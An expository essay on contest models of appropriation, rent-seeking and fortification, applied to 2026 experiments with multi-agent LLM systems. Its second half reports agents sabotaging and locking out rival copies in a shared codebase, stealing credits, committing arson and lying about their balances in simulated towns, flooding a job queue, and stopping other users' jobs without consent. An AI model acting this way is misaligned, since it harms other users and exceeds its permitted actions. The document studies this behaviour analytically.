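# Property rights and institutions that lower the returns to appropriation

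## How contest models divide effort between taking and making

Property rights are the rules that determine who may use a thing, profit from it and pass it on. Most of economics studies what people do when those rules hold, while a smaller branch, the economics of conflict, studies what they do when the rules hold only in part. A baker, for example, can bake bread, but can also steal it, sue for it, or lobby for a law that hands over someone else's. Appropriation is effort spent to obtain what someone else holds or has produced, without their consent and without adding to the total available.

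How much effort goes into appropriation depends on its returns, which institutions can change. This holds for farmers who draw on the same river and for firms in a lawsuit. It may also hold for LLM agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out) when several of them share code, computing power or a market. The standard tool for calculating how much effort goes into appropriation is the contest model, a game-theoretic model simple enough to solve by hand.

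### The assumption of free and perfect enforcement

Skaperdas's *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* starts from the textbook account of exchange, in which Robinson has fish, Xena has coconuts, and theory predicts the price at which they trade. But Xena is also a warrior princess, and she could hit Robinson over the head with a coconut and take his fish. The textbook model does not include this option, so its people haggle to the last penny but never steal.

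Economic models that leave out the option of taking from others assume, usually without saying so, that property rights enforce themselves perfectly and at no cost. Under this assumption, no valid claim ever fails, and nobody pays for locks, guards, courts or lawyers. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, call this "Nirvana", borrowing the word from the economist Harold Demsetz.

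Skaperdas and Vaidya compare the costs of conflict with the distortions that economics courses emphasize. Estimates of the efficiency loss from taxation run from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent of GDP, and those for trade restrictions from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. World military spending alone was about 2.3 percent of world GDP in 2023, and in one estimate they cite, the welfare cost of conflict, averaged over many countries and thirty years, is 8 percent of consumption. The comparison is rough because a military budget is a gross outlay, part of which buys safety or useful technology, while an efficiency loss is net. Still, it is hard to justify leaving a cost of that size out of a model.

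### Where the theory came from

The distinction between taking and making is older than contest models. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested people act either with the consent of those they affect, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. In 1906, Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort between producing goods and appropriating goods that others had produced. Both then developed the theory of contract and production.

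In 1954, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published what seems to be the first formal model of the choice between producing and taking. He intended it for studying economic development. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, judge that it had no discernible influence.

Studies in the 1950s and 1960s found that monopolies and tariffs cost society surprisingly little, an awkward result for economists, who opposed both. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in a 2008 collection) explains what those studies left out. Theft itself only transfers wealth from the owner to the thief. But the chance to steal also leads some people to put time and money into stealing and owners to buy locks, and society loses the resources both sides use. The effort that firms put into winning a tariff or a monopoly is lost in the same way.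 Economists came to call such effort rent-seeking, "rent" being the extra income that the privilege brings.

By the 1970s a few writers were modelling predation directly. Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, singles out two early articles. Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer (1974) described a "natural equilibrium" among people who steal from one another, and Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart (1982) modelled agents with both offence and defence. Most later work builds on the version in Hirshleifer's own papers of the late 1980s. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, then showed that a world without property rights need not end in open conflict, and that power tends to go to the agent with less productive resources.

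### Turning effort into shares

A factory's inputs work together. Two litigants' legal bills work against each other, and a model of conflict needs a function that allows for this. The contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of rivals into shares of a prize or chances of winning it. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare it to the production function of ordinary economics, with the difference that what comes out is a set of probabilities of winning and losing. For two agents who spend efforts g1 and g2, the usual form gives agent 1

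p1 = g1^m / (g1^m + g2^m)

and agent 2 the rest. Tullock introduced this ratio form to the study of rent-seeking in 1980. With m = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket.

The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a lead in effort raises an agent's share. If one side puts in 60 units of effort and the other 40, the first gets 60 percent when m = 1, 69 percent when m = 2, and 55 percent when m = 0.5. As m approaches zero, the split approaches 50-50 regardless of effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation by Hao Jia in which a higher m means less noise, so that the result depends more on effort and less on luck.

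One can read p1 as either the probability of taking everything or a guaranteed share of the whole. Risk-neutral agents behave the same way under both readings.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out a mathematical justification for the ratio form. Given one or two technical conditions, it is the only formula that meets five requirements: more effort always improves an agent's chances; chances depend on the efforts made, not on who makes them; a contest among some of the agents is unaffected by the efforts of those who stay out; removing a contestant leaves the others' relative chances unchanged; and measuring effort in dollars or cents makes no difference. Corchón doubts the requirement about removing a contestant, and gives a sports league as a counterexample. A team that wins the league half the time when three teams play may win it every time when one of the others withdraws, because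 the results against that third team were deciding the order. The problem does not arise with only two agents.

A more important practical weakness is the lack of empirical estimates. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field in 2007, they knew of none for any contest success function, though economists have long estimated production functions. The numbers below therefore show how the parts of the model relate to each other and are not forecasts of how much any real group will steal.

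### The basic model, step by step

Two identical agents each have R units of a resource, which might be hours, money or computing time. Agent 1 puts g1 into taking and the remaining R − g1 into production, where one unit of resource makes one unit of output. Agent 2 does likewise. All the output lands in a common pool of 2R − g1 − g2, and the contest success function divides it. Agent 1 therefore receives

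V1 = p1 × (2R − g1 − g2).

Moving one more unit from making to taking affects this payoff in two ways. It raises agent 1's share of the pool, and it shrinks the pool by one unit. Agent 1 bears only the fraction p1 of that loss, and the rival bears the rest. The whole result follows from this difference between the taker's loss and the pair's combined loss.

Agent 1 does best where the gain from the larger share equals the loss from the smaller pool. The gain per unit is the slope of p1,

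m × g1^(m−1) × g2^m / (g1^m + g2^m)²,

times the size of the pool. Since the agents are identical, look for an equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither would depart alone) in which both spend the same g. The slope then simplifies to m/(4g), the pool is 2(R − g), and p1 is one half. Setting gain equal to loss gives

[m/(4g)] × 2(R − g) = 1/2,

which rearranges to m(R − g) = g, and so

g = mR / (1 + m).

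With m = 1, half of all resources go to taking. If R = 100, each agent puts 50 into the contest and 50 into production. The pool holds 100 units instead of the 200 it could have held, and each agent gets 50. Because both put the same amount into the contest, they split the pool evenly, as they would have if neither had fought over it.

The two agents cannot simply agree to stop fighting over the pool, because nobody in the model can enforce the agreement. If agent 2 makes no effort to take the pool, agent 1 can seize all of it with the smallest positive effort, and agent 2 knows this.

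The effort g both takes the rival's output and protects one's own. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011), in *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, therefore count defending one's product as a form of appropriation. The narrower definition given above excludes pure defence, such as a lock, which cannot be used to attack. Pure defence has rather different effects, which Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim worked out in a separate model.

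### Adding security

Now let some output be safe. Security, s, is the fraction of an agent's output that others cannot contest. Agent 1 keeps s of what it makes, and only the remainder goes into the pool:

V1 = s(R − g1) + (1 − s) × p1 × (2R − g1 − g2).

Take m = 1 and repeat the steps. The gain from one more unit of taking is now (1 − s)(R − g)/(2g), because there is less to win. The loss is s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2, because the taker bears the full cost of the safe output that it fails to make and half the cost of the rest. Setting the two equal gives (1 − s)(R − g) = (1 + s)g, and therefore

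g = R(1 − s) / 2.

For R = 100:

| Security s | Taking, per agent | Production, per agent | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95 | 190 |

Security thus discourages taking in two ways. It shrinks the prize, and it increases what a taker loses by producing less. A taker who produces one unit less loses half a unit when s = 0 and 0.95 units when s = 0.9.

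This model simplifies the published ones by assuming identical agents, one round and no destruction. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a slightly different setup, in which two parties dispute a given income Y, of which a share σ is secure. When fighting destroys nothing, each party spends (1 − σ)Y/4 on arms, which equals the formula just derived when Y = 2R.

The straight-line decline in the table is specific to the ratio form, and taking can fall much faster under another success function. Hirshleifer also studied a form in which the winner depends on the difference between the two efforts, with p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g2 − g1))), where k is the decisiveness parameter. With k = 0.02, R = 100 and no security, each agent again spends 50 units on taking. When security rises to one third, each agent still spends 33 units in the ratio form but none in the difference form. A tiny effort against an unarmed rival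 wins everything in the ratio form but only slightly more than half in the difference form, which may not be worth the effort. Whether partial security only reduces appropriation or can end it therefore depends on how contests work at very low levels of effort, which nobody has measured.

### Who loses when agents differ

Identical agents lose equally, but when their endowments differ, the ratio form produces what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Suppose one agent has 130 units and the other 70, with m = 1 and no security. Both spend 50 on taking, which is half the average endowment. The richer agent produces 80 and the poorer one 20, and they split the pool of 100 evenly, even though the richer one started with almost twice as much. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that this result may not hold when the two agents' inputs complement each other in production.

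Differences in productivity can even reverse the ranking of incomes. Suppose both agents again have 100 units of resource, but agent 1 makes four units of output from each and agent 2 makes one. With secure property they would earn 400 and 100. If all output is open to contest, agent 1 spends about 42 units on taking and agent 2 about 83, because agent 1 gives up four times as much output for each unit diverted from production. The pool comes to 250, of which agent 1 contributes more than nine tenths and receives a third.

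This is the inverse relation between productivity and power in Skaperdas's 1992 article. Over time, it can hold back productivity, because an agent who would get a smaller share by becoming more productive may turn down a better technique even when it is free. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention the water mill as a possible example. The Romans had it by the first century, but it came into general use only in the eleventh, though the delay could have other explanations. This logic suggests that the table above understates the losses from insecurity, since it holds the agents' skills fixed.

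### Contests over a prize from outside

In some contest models, agents fight over something that already exists, such as a licence, a subsidy, a vein of ore or a block of unclaimed server time. *Production Conflict Models* compares this rent-seeking approach with models in which agents produce the pool they fight over, and warns that the choice between them can shape the conclusions.

The arithmetic is short. Let n agents compete for a prize worth V, with m = 1. Each receives V times its share of total effort, less what it spends. In equilibrium each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they spend

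(n − 1)V / n.

Rent dissipation is the part of a prize's value that rivals use up in competing for it. When the contest's decisiveness is 1, two rivals use up half the prize, ten use up 90 percent, and a hundred use up 99 percent. Each new rival leads the others to put in somewhat less effort, but total effort still rises. With decisiveness m, the total is m(n − 1)V/n, where n is the number of rivals and V is the value of the prize.

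That last formula works only while m is no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and barely more than 1 for many. With ten rivals and m = 2, for example, it implies that they would together spend 1.8 times the prize, but any of them could do better by not competing. Tullock noticed this problem himself. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) replaces the Tullock form with a cubic one that can still be solved. In that model, waste peaks at an intermediate strength of suppression and falls once rivals begin to randomize their effort, so the lower waste comes with less predictable behaviour.

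Spending also rises in proportion to the value of the prize, V. Skaperdas and Vaidya model a small country where two groups dispute some of the oil land, and their spending on arms rises with the world price of oil. Over a range of world prices just above the domestic price, the extra arming costs more than the country gains from exporting, so it would be better off not trading. If the land is secure, trade never hurts the country, as in the textbook model.

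Not every contest is wasteful. In their 2011 chapter, Garfinkel and Skaperdas exclude sports and promotion contests from their definition of conflict because spectators enjoy the athletes' effort and firms profit from their staff's effort. Corchón concludes that a planner would shut down a fight over a monopoly but might well subsidize a race to invent something.

### The levers

An institution can act on any term in these formulas. To see several at once, add two things to the basic model: a bonus b for each unit that an agent produces, which rivals cannot touch, and a charge t on each unit of effort that it spends on taking, which it pays out of safe holdings. The same steps as before give

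g = m(1 − s)R / [1 + s + m(1 − s) + 2(b + t)].

The contestable share, 1 − s, has the strongest effect, since reducing it to zero ends appropriation whatever the other values are. When it is above zero, raising s and lowering m reinforce each other. With R = 100 and m = 1, raising s from 0 to 0.5 cuts taking from 50 to 25, and also lowering m to 0.5 cuts it to 14.

Decisiveness falls when extra effort no longer increases a party's share, as under a lottery or a rule of equal division that ignores effort. Skaperdas and Vaidya study a family of division rules in which a weight β sets how much arms count. The resources put into arms are proportional to β, and at β = 0 nobody arms. However, an unarmed party is easy to defeat, so equal division at β = 0 holds only if fighting would destroy at least half of what is in dispute. If fighting would destroy less, a peaceful rule has to give the stronger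 side a larger share.

In these models, raising the unit cost of appropriation equally for everyone does not reduce the resources spent on it. If each unit of contest effort becomes twice as expensive in real resources for both agents, they buy half as many units and spend the same amount as before. The same result holds in Corchón's formula for a fixed prize, where effort per agent is m(n − 1)V/(n²c) and c is the unit cost. Each agent's spending is c times effort, so it does not depend on c.

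Two other changes on the cost side do reduce waste. The first is to make costs rise more steeply with effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the dissipation rate as (1/γ)(N − 1)/N when N rivals face costs proportional to effort raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, they waste no more than half the prize, however many rivals there are. (This is mathematically equivalent to lowering decisiveness, since a steep cost with m = 1 gives the same result as a linear cost with m = 1/γ.) The second is the charge t, such as a fine. A fine discourages the taker like any other cost, but the money goes to someone else rather than being used up.

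Doubling both agents' productivity doubles output but doesn't change how they divide their effort, because it raises the output an agent gives up by taking and the value of the pool in the same proportion. A reward for producing changes that division only if rivals cannot contest it. The formula adds b and t, so a secure bonus of half a unit for making has the same effect on behaviour as a charge of half a unit on taking. Either one cuts g from 50 to 33, but they differ in who pays. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model by Grossman in which property owners gain by taxing themselves to subsidize wages, because better-paid workers spend less time on extralegal taking.

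Some evidence from Colombia suggests that conflict depends on both the size of the prize and what fighters could earn by working instead. Oindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that higher oil prices increased conflict there, while higher coffee prices did not. Coffee farming needs many workers, so a higher price raises wages and makes fighters harder to recruit. Because oil production employs few people, a higher oil price mostly enlarges the prize. Between 1998 and 2005, the oil price rose by 137 percent, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an additional 14 percent.

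All these calculations treat s, m and the other parameters as if changing them took no resources, which again assumes that enforcement is free. In practice, security takes resources, and somebody strong enough has to supply it. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that security takes a long time to build, through investment in courts and internal order, and is probably much easier to destroy.

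## What AI agents do when claims to a shared resource are not secure

The contest model predicts that agents who share an unprotected resource will spend part of their effort taking it from one another. In 2026, several groups of researchers put LLM agents in roughly this position. The agents sabotaged each other's work, flooded a job queue, stole credits and emptied a common energy reserve. These outcomes look alike but arise from different problems, and the contest model explains only some of them.

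Appropriation occurs when an agent tries to take something that another agent holds or has made. Over-use does not require an earlier owner. It occurs when users together draw more from a common-pool resource than the resource can replace. A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep users out of and that each user's take reduces for the rest. A goal conflict arises when no single outcome can satisfy all the agents' instructions, even if the agents agree on what belongs to whom. If two people order the same house painted in different colours, for example, a lock that would stop a thief does not resolve their conflict.

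### Conflicting instructions: three copies and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of goal conflict. The company started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a server program written in Python, and Anthropic told each copy to rewrite it in a different language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

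Copies of every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They guarded their own work, sabotaged their rivals' and in many episodes locked them out. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent shuts out the rest), passivity (all but one give up), truce (all agree to a settlement) and not settled. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 percent of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologized in written notes, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

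The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later gave the others their access back. Anthropic interprets this to mean that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action faster.

This is a contest over a single indivisible prize, since the program can end up in only one language. By the formula for an outside prize, three rivals use up two thirds of the prize's value when decisiveness is 1. Decisiveness was probably much higher here, because a successful lockout settles everything at once. Above 1.5, the limit for three rivals, an agent may do better by staying out, and some of Anthropic's agents did give up.

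A contest model fits these agents only loosely, though. It takes the value of winning as given, whereas the agents wanted to win only because of an instruction, and they could stop once they saw that the instructions clashed. This may be why truces held with nobody to enforce them. The agents lacked a decision about whose instruction took priority, and giving one of them ownership of the server would have helped only by making that decision. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to choose the language. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also treats the experiment as a case of conflict, distinct from collusion and from miscoordination.

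Agents can also avoid such fights by staying out of each other's way. In another Anthropic experiment, swarms of up to 80 agents each had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared code repository, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the main version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files, though nobody had assigned files to owners. This informal division eliminated many conflicts but also most of the collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work.

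### A job queue as a contest for slots

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for each of the 117 jobs the system accepted.

The agents' competition for slots most closely resembles the contest for an outside prize, in which effort only changes who gets it. Nobody owned the slots beforehand, so the agents were not strictly taking them from each other. If the system picks at random among waiting requests, an agent that sends twice as many as its rivals doubles its odds against them.

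The model also accounts for the large number of requests. When the prize is fixed, halving the resources needed for a unit of effort doubles the number of units each agent expends. A request takes a program almost no resources, so the number of requests grows until something else, such as bandwidth, limits it. The loss consists of the computing power the requests used and the jobs they crowded out. Because each request uses so little, 2.4 million of them do not mean enormous waste. Anthropic does not give the queue's capacity, so the figure of 117 does not show how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed. The company's figures also come from a single run.

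Anthropic stresses a different cause, the tendency of copies of one model to do the same thing in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In the contest model, identical agents also choose identical effort, so the queue experiment cannot show whether the agents acted alike because they were copies or because they faced the same incentives. An experiment in which different models share a queue might distinguish the two explanations. A limit on requests per agent would help under either one.

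When agents make similar choices, their group can get less done, even if no agent gains from outdoing another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to option A and at least two to option B. In one comparison, the prompts gave the nine agents different numbers instead of the same one. Total requests for A barely changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216, but the choices now varied within each group, and nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs.

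### Theft in five simulated towns

An experiment on appropriation itself needs agents that own something and a way to take it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town with both. Ten LLM agents spent 15 days there, with more than 120 tools for moving, talking, voting and other actions. Each began with three credits. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it reached zero. One tool let an agent steal all of a nearby agent's credits, up to ten. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed them.

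The researchers ran five such worlds that differed only in the models behind the agents. The table gives one representative run of each.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98 percent of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime kept rising to the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All dead within four days |
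| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes cast; over within seven days |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crime rose fast, then levelled off |

The crime totals above zero come from press reports, with those for the Grok and mixed worlds from Gizmodo and the other two from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. Akkil and colleagues, who list offences by agent, show only 237 for the mixed world, so the press may have used another run or a broader definition of crime.

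Few of these crimes were appropriation. Of the 237 offences in the mixed world, 24 were thefts. Another 55 were arson, which destroys property without transferring it to the arsonist, and the rest were violence or threats. The crime count also leaves out credits that agents gave willingly because another agent had lied to them. Agents in the peaceful Claude world told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, while the ledger showed credits in their accounts. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages there, more than in any other world, although one lie sent to five agents counts as five.

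The worlds show even less about how agents respond to the returns from taking. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the released logs to rebuild the simulation. They concluded that crime brought the criminal nothing of value, that the agents died from lack of energy and not from crime, and that nobody acted on reports of crime. The first conclusion seems right for violence. The prompt named punching as a way to gain "Influence", but Influence had no effect in the original world.

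The conclusion goes too far for theft, since stolen credits did change hands. Akkil and colleagues cite a theft, confirmed by the ledger, of five credits, more than an agent's starting balance. Still, the credits may not have been worth much, because some agents died with credits they could have used to recharge. Nobody varied the gain from stealing or the share of credits that was safe. A closer test of the contest model would let agents divide their effort between producing and taking, and would vary the return to each activity. The game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) at least has separate decisions about production and aggression.

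The five worlds show that behaviour under the same rules depends heavily on the AI model. The basic contest model does not account for these differences, because it gives everyone the same motives. The other agents in a world also seem to matter. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in the all-Grok world and in 0.4 percent in the mixed world. A Claude agent that committed no offences in the all-Claude world stole twice from a Gemini agent that had burned down the Claude agent's home. However, the prompts encouraged some agents to cause trouble. One role description, for a "conflict mediator", told the agent to "manufacture productive conflict".

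### A reserve that every agent may use

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied over-use of a shared resource. They call it "over-appropriation" because researchers who study common-pool resources use "appropriation" for any withdrawal, even a permitted one. No agent in their experiment could take what another held.

Four copies of one model each managed a small electricity user with its own solar surplus and battery. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so together the four needed 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. An agent could also cut its consumption or put some of its surplus into the reserve. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and that heavy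 draws could reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see what the others drew.

The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled. They tested three models, with ten runs of 24 rounds in each condition. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest, as a fraction of that level.

| Fastest refill per round (demand is 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
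|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when refilling could match demand and ran it down when refilling could not. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. The same agents bore the consequences later, needing more than 93 percent of their expensive backup electricity in the second half of the run.

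A standard model of over-use, which goes back to H. Scott Gordon's 1954 article on fisheries, shows how this differs from a contest. Suppose that n users share a fishery. Each puts in effort x at a cost of c per unit, and total effort is X. Each unit of effort brings in fish worth A − bX, because everyone catches less when the others fish more. A user earns x(A − bX − c) and does best where A − c − bX − bx = 0. If all users are alike, X = nx, and therefore

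X = [n/(n + 1)] × (A − c)/b.

At X = (A − c)/b, the fishery makes no profit. A single owner would stop at half that level. Four users go to 80 percent of it and together make 64 percent of the owner's profit, while ten users together make 33 percent.

Effort in this model catches fish, whereas effort in a contest only moves things from one party to another. The waste arises because each user ignores the losses its catch imposes on the others. Fewer users, a cap on the total, or a higher cost per unit of effort would save the fishery, but protecting each boat's catch from thieves would not, because the security parameter s does not appear in the formula.

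When requests in the energy experiment exceeded what was left in the reserve, each agent got a share proportional to its request, as in a contest with the ratio form and m = 1. But no agent could request more than it still needed that night, so agents could not inflate their requests as in Anthropic's job queue.

Selfishness alone does not explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how users would behave if each cared only about its own present and future supply. Users who valued each round at 95 percent of the one before kept the reserve healthy in every condition. At 90 percent, they ran it down in the two scarce conditions, with shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582, close to those of the LLM agents. The agents acted as if they were impatient, but the cause could also be poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate. The experiment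 does not distinguish between these causes. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 in the scarcest condition but did not help the other two models.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines a more ordinary situation, in which several people each send their own agent to a shared resource. It compares these teams with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which providers bill language model use. One scenario had four researchers, whose jobs needed 288 million tokens, and a budget of 100 million.

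With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible value when their agents could message each other and 7 percent when they could not. With Sonnet 5, they achieved 12 percent with messages and 2 percent without. The coordinators achieved 64 percent with Opus 5 and 32 percent with Sonnet 5.

Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, those based on Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and those based on Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged whether the users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Interfering with jobs in this way comes closest to appropriation, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. One likely reason is that stopping a minor job frees tokens for an important one.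 In the contest model, by contrast, taking never adds to the total.

Most of the loss had other causes. In teams of four, 66 percent of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. In a contest with equal rivals and m = 1, each rival would do less as the number of rivals grew, but none would drop out. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. They had no one to set priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

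An agent can also appear to disregard others because their messages reach it too late. In a setting with shared food orders and travel bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65 to 77 percent of the team runs, depending on the model, but the agent that placed the final order had often not seen the request. The researchers repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of these runs, compared with 46 percent in repeats without the rule.

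In a simulated clinic, the agents respected existing claims too much. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get a same-day visit only if an agent rebooked a routine appointment. Among the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to see in time, more than half got a later date because the agents would not move anyone. The researchers then told the agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from any caller, and book before ending the call. The share of urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked, rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

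## Owners who defend their own claims

A farmer can fence a field, a shopkeeper can bolt a door, and a programmer can put a password on a server, all without courts or police. If such measures were always enough, people could hold property securely without a higher authority. The basic contest model hardly allows for this, because it treats taking property and protecting it as the same kind of effort.

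Fortification, such as building a wall, is effort that only defends. Some measures fall between defense and appropriation. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, for example, lockouts protected one agent's work by shutting the other agents out of their own.

### How high a wall stops an attack

The standard model of pure defence comes from Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares* (1995). Two agents divide their resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications. They build the fortifications first, so each sees the other's defences before deciding whether to buy weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the model uses an asymmetric contest success function, in which a unit of defence and a unit of offence can differ in strength. Grossman and Kim were mainly interested in a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which neither agent buys weapons and both keep everything they own.

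A simplified version shows when this happens. An owner has wealth K, say a store of grain, and builds fortifications H. A rival then buys weapons G. The owner keeps the share

H / (H + θG),

where θ is the effectiveness of weapons against fortifications. With θ = 1, equal spending leaves the owner with half. The raid also destroys a fraction d of whatever the rival takes. Each unit of weapons or fortifications costs one unit of income, and nobody can steal income. The rival's profit from attacking is therefore

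(1 − d)K × θG/(H + θG) − G.

The first unit of weapons gains (1 − d)θK/H and costs 1. Every later unit gains less than the one before, so if the first does not pay, none will. The rival stays unarmed when

H ≥ (1 − d)θK.

Economists call this condition deterrence, although the wall works by lowering the yield of an attack and adds no penalty afterwards.

If K = 100, θ = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the rival gains 40/H from the first weapon. Against a wall of 20 that gain is 2, so the rival attacks. He buys about 17 units of weapons, and the owner keeps 71 of the 100 units of grain. Against a wall of 40, the gain only equals what the rival spends on the weapon, so he does not attack and the owner keeps all 100. After subtracting the wall, the owner has 60 units with the higher wall and 51 with the lower one. Destruction helps the owner here because it reduces what the rival gains by attacking. If the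 rival would ruin half the grain, a wall of 25 would stop him.

Full security is not always worth its cost. When the wall is too low to stop the rival, the owner keeps a share of the wealth equal to the square root of H/[(1 − d)θK]. The owner does best to build the full wall if it costs no more than half the wealth, which means (1 − d)θ ≤ 1/2. If it would cost more, the owner does better to build a wall of K/[4(1 − d)θ] and accept some theft.

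### Why the wall has to come first

Peace in this model depends on the order of moves. Suppose the owner and the rival choose at the same time. If the rival buys no weapons, the owner would rather save the cost of the wall, but the rival then has a reason to attack. In the example, the owner then spends about 20 on fortifications and the rival about 16 on weapons, and the owner again keeps 71 of the 100.

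Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, find the same difficulty in a model in which the winner takes everything the defender has produced. Suppose the defender starts with one unit, both sides pay the same for arms, and the attacker can afford all it wants. A defence of 0.5 would make any attack unprofitable. But a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing, which would make an attack profitable, so there is no equilibrium in which neither side arms. Instead, the defender spends 0.28, the attacker spends 0.31, and the attacker wins 53 percent of the time. The defender ends up with 0.34 on average. If it could commit to a defence of 0.5 beforehand, it would keep the remaining 0.5 for certain.

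Self-protection brings peace only when rivals can see it and the owner cannot easily undo it. A stone wall meets both conditions, while a plan to hire guards if trouble comes meets neither. Even then, production may suffer. In *Perfectly Secure Property Rights and Production Inefficiencies in Tullock Contests*, Kolmar (2008) compares several orders of moves and, by Chowdhury and Topolyan's account, finds that incentives to produce remain inefficient even where property becomes perfectly secure.

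People seem to learn to play such games roughly as the theory predicts. Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, tested a related model by Grossman and Kim over eight rounds. The model predicts no predation when offence is weak, full predation when it is stronger, and partial predation when it is stronger still. Participants' choices moved clearly towards these predictions, mostly in the first several rounds. This gives the theory some support, but players in a laboratory game know exactly how effective an attack will be, and few property owners do.

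### What happens as weapons improve

The next table extends the example to two identical owners, each with wealth of 100, who can fortify and attack. Raids again destroy a fifth of what they take. The last column shows what each owner keeps, plus what they steal, minus their spending on walls and weapons.

| Effectiveness of weapons θ | Fortifications | Weapons | Share of own wealth kept | Final holdings |
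|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 31 | 19 | 63% | 43 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 31% | 53 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 13% | 68 |

In the first two rows nobody steals, but the owners spend a fifth and then two fifths of their wealth on walls, a loss that a count of thefts would miss. Skaperdas and Vaidya likewise observe that in actual economies, enforcement by the state and by citizens is expensive even when property rights are reasonably secure.

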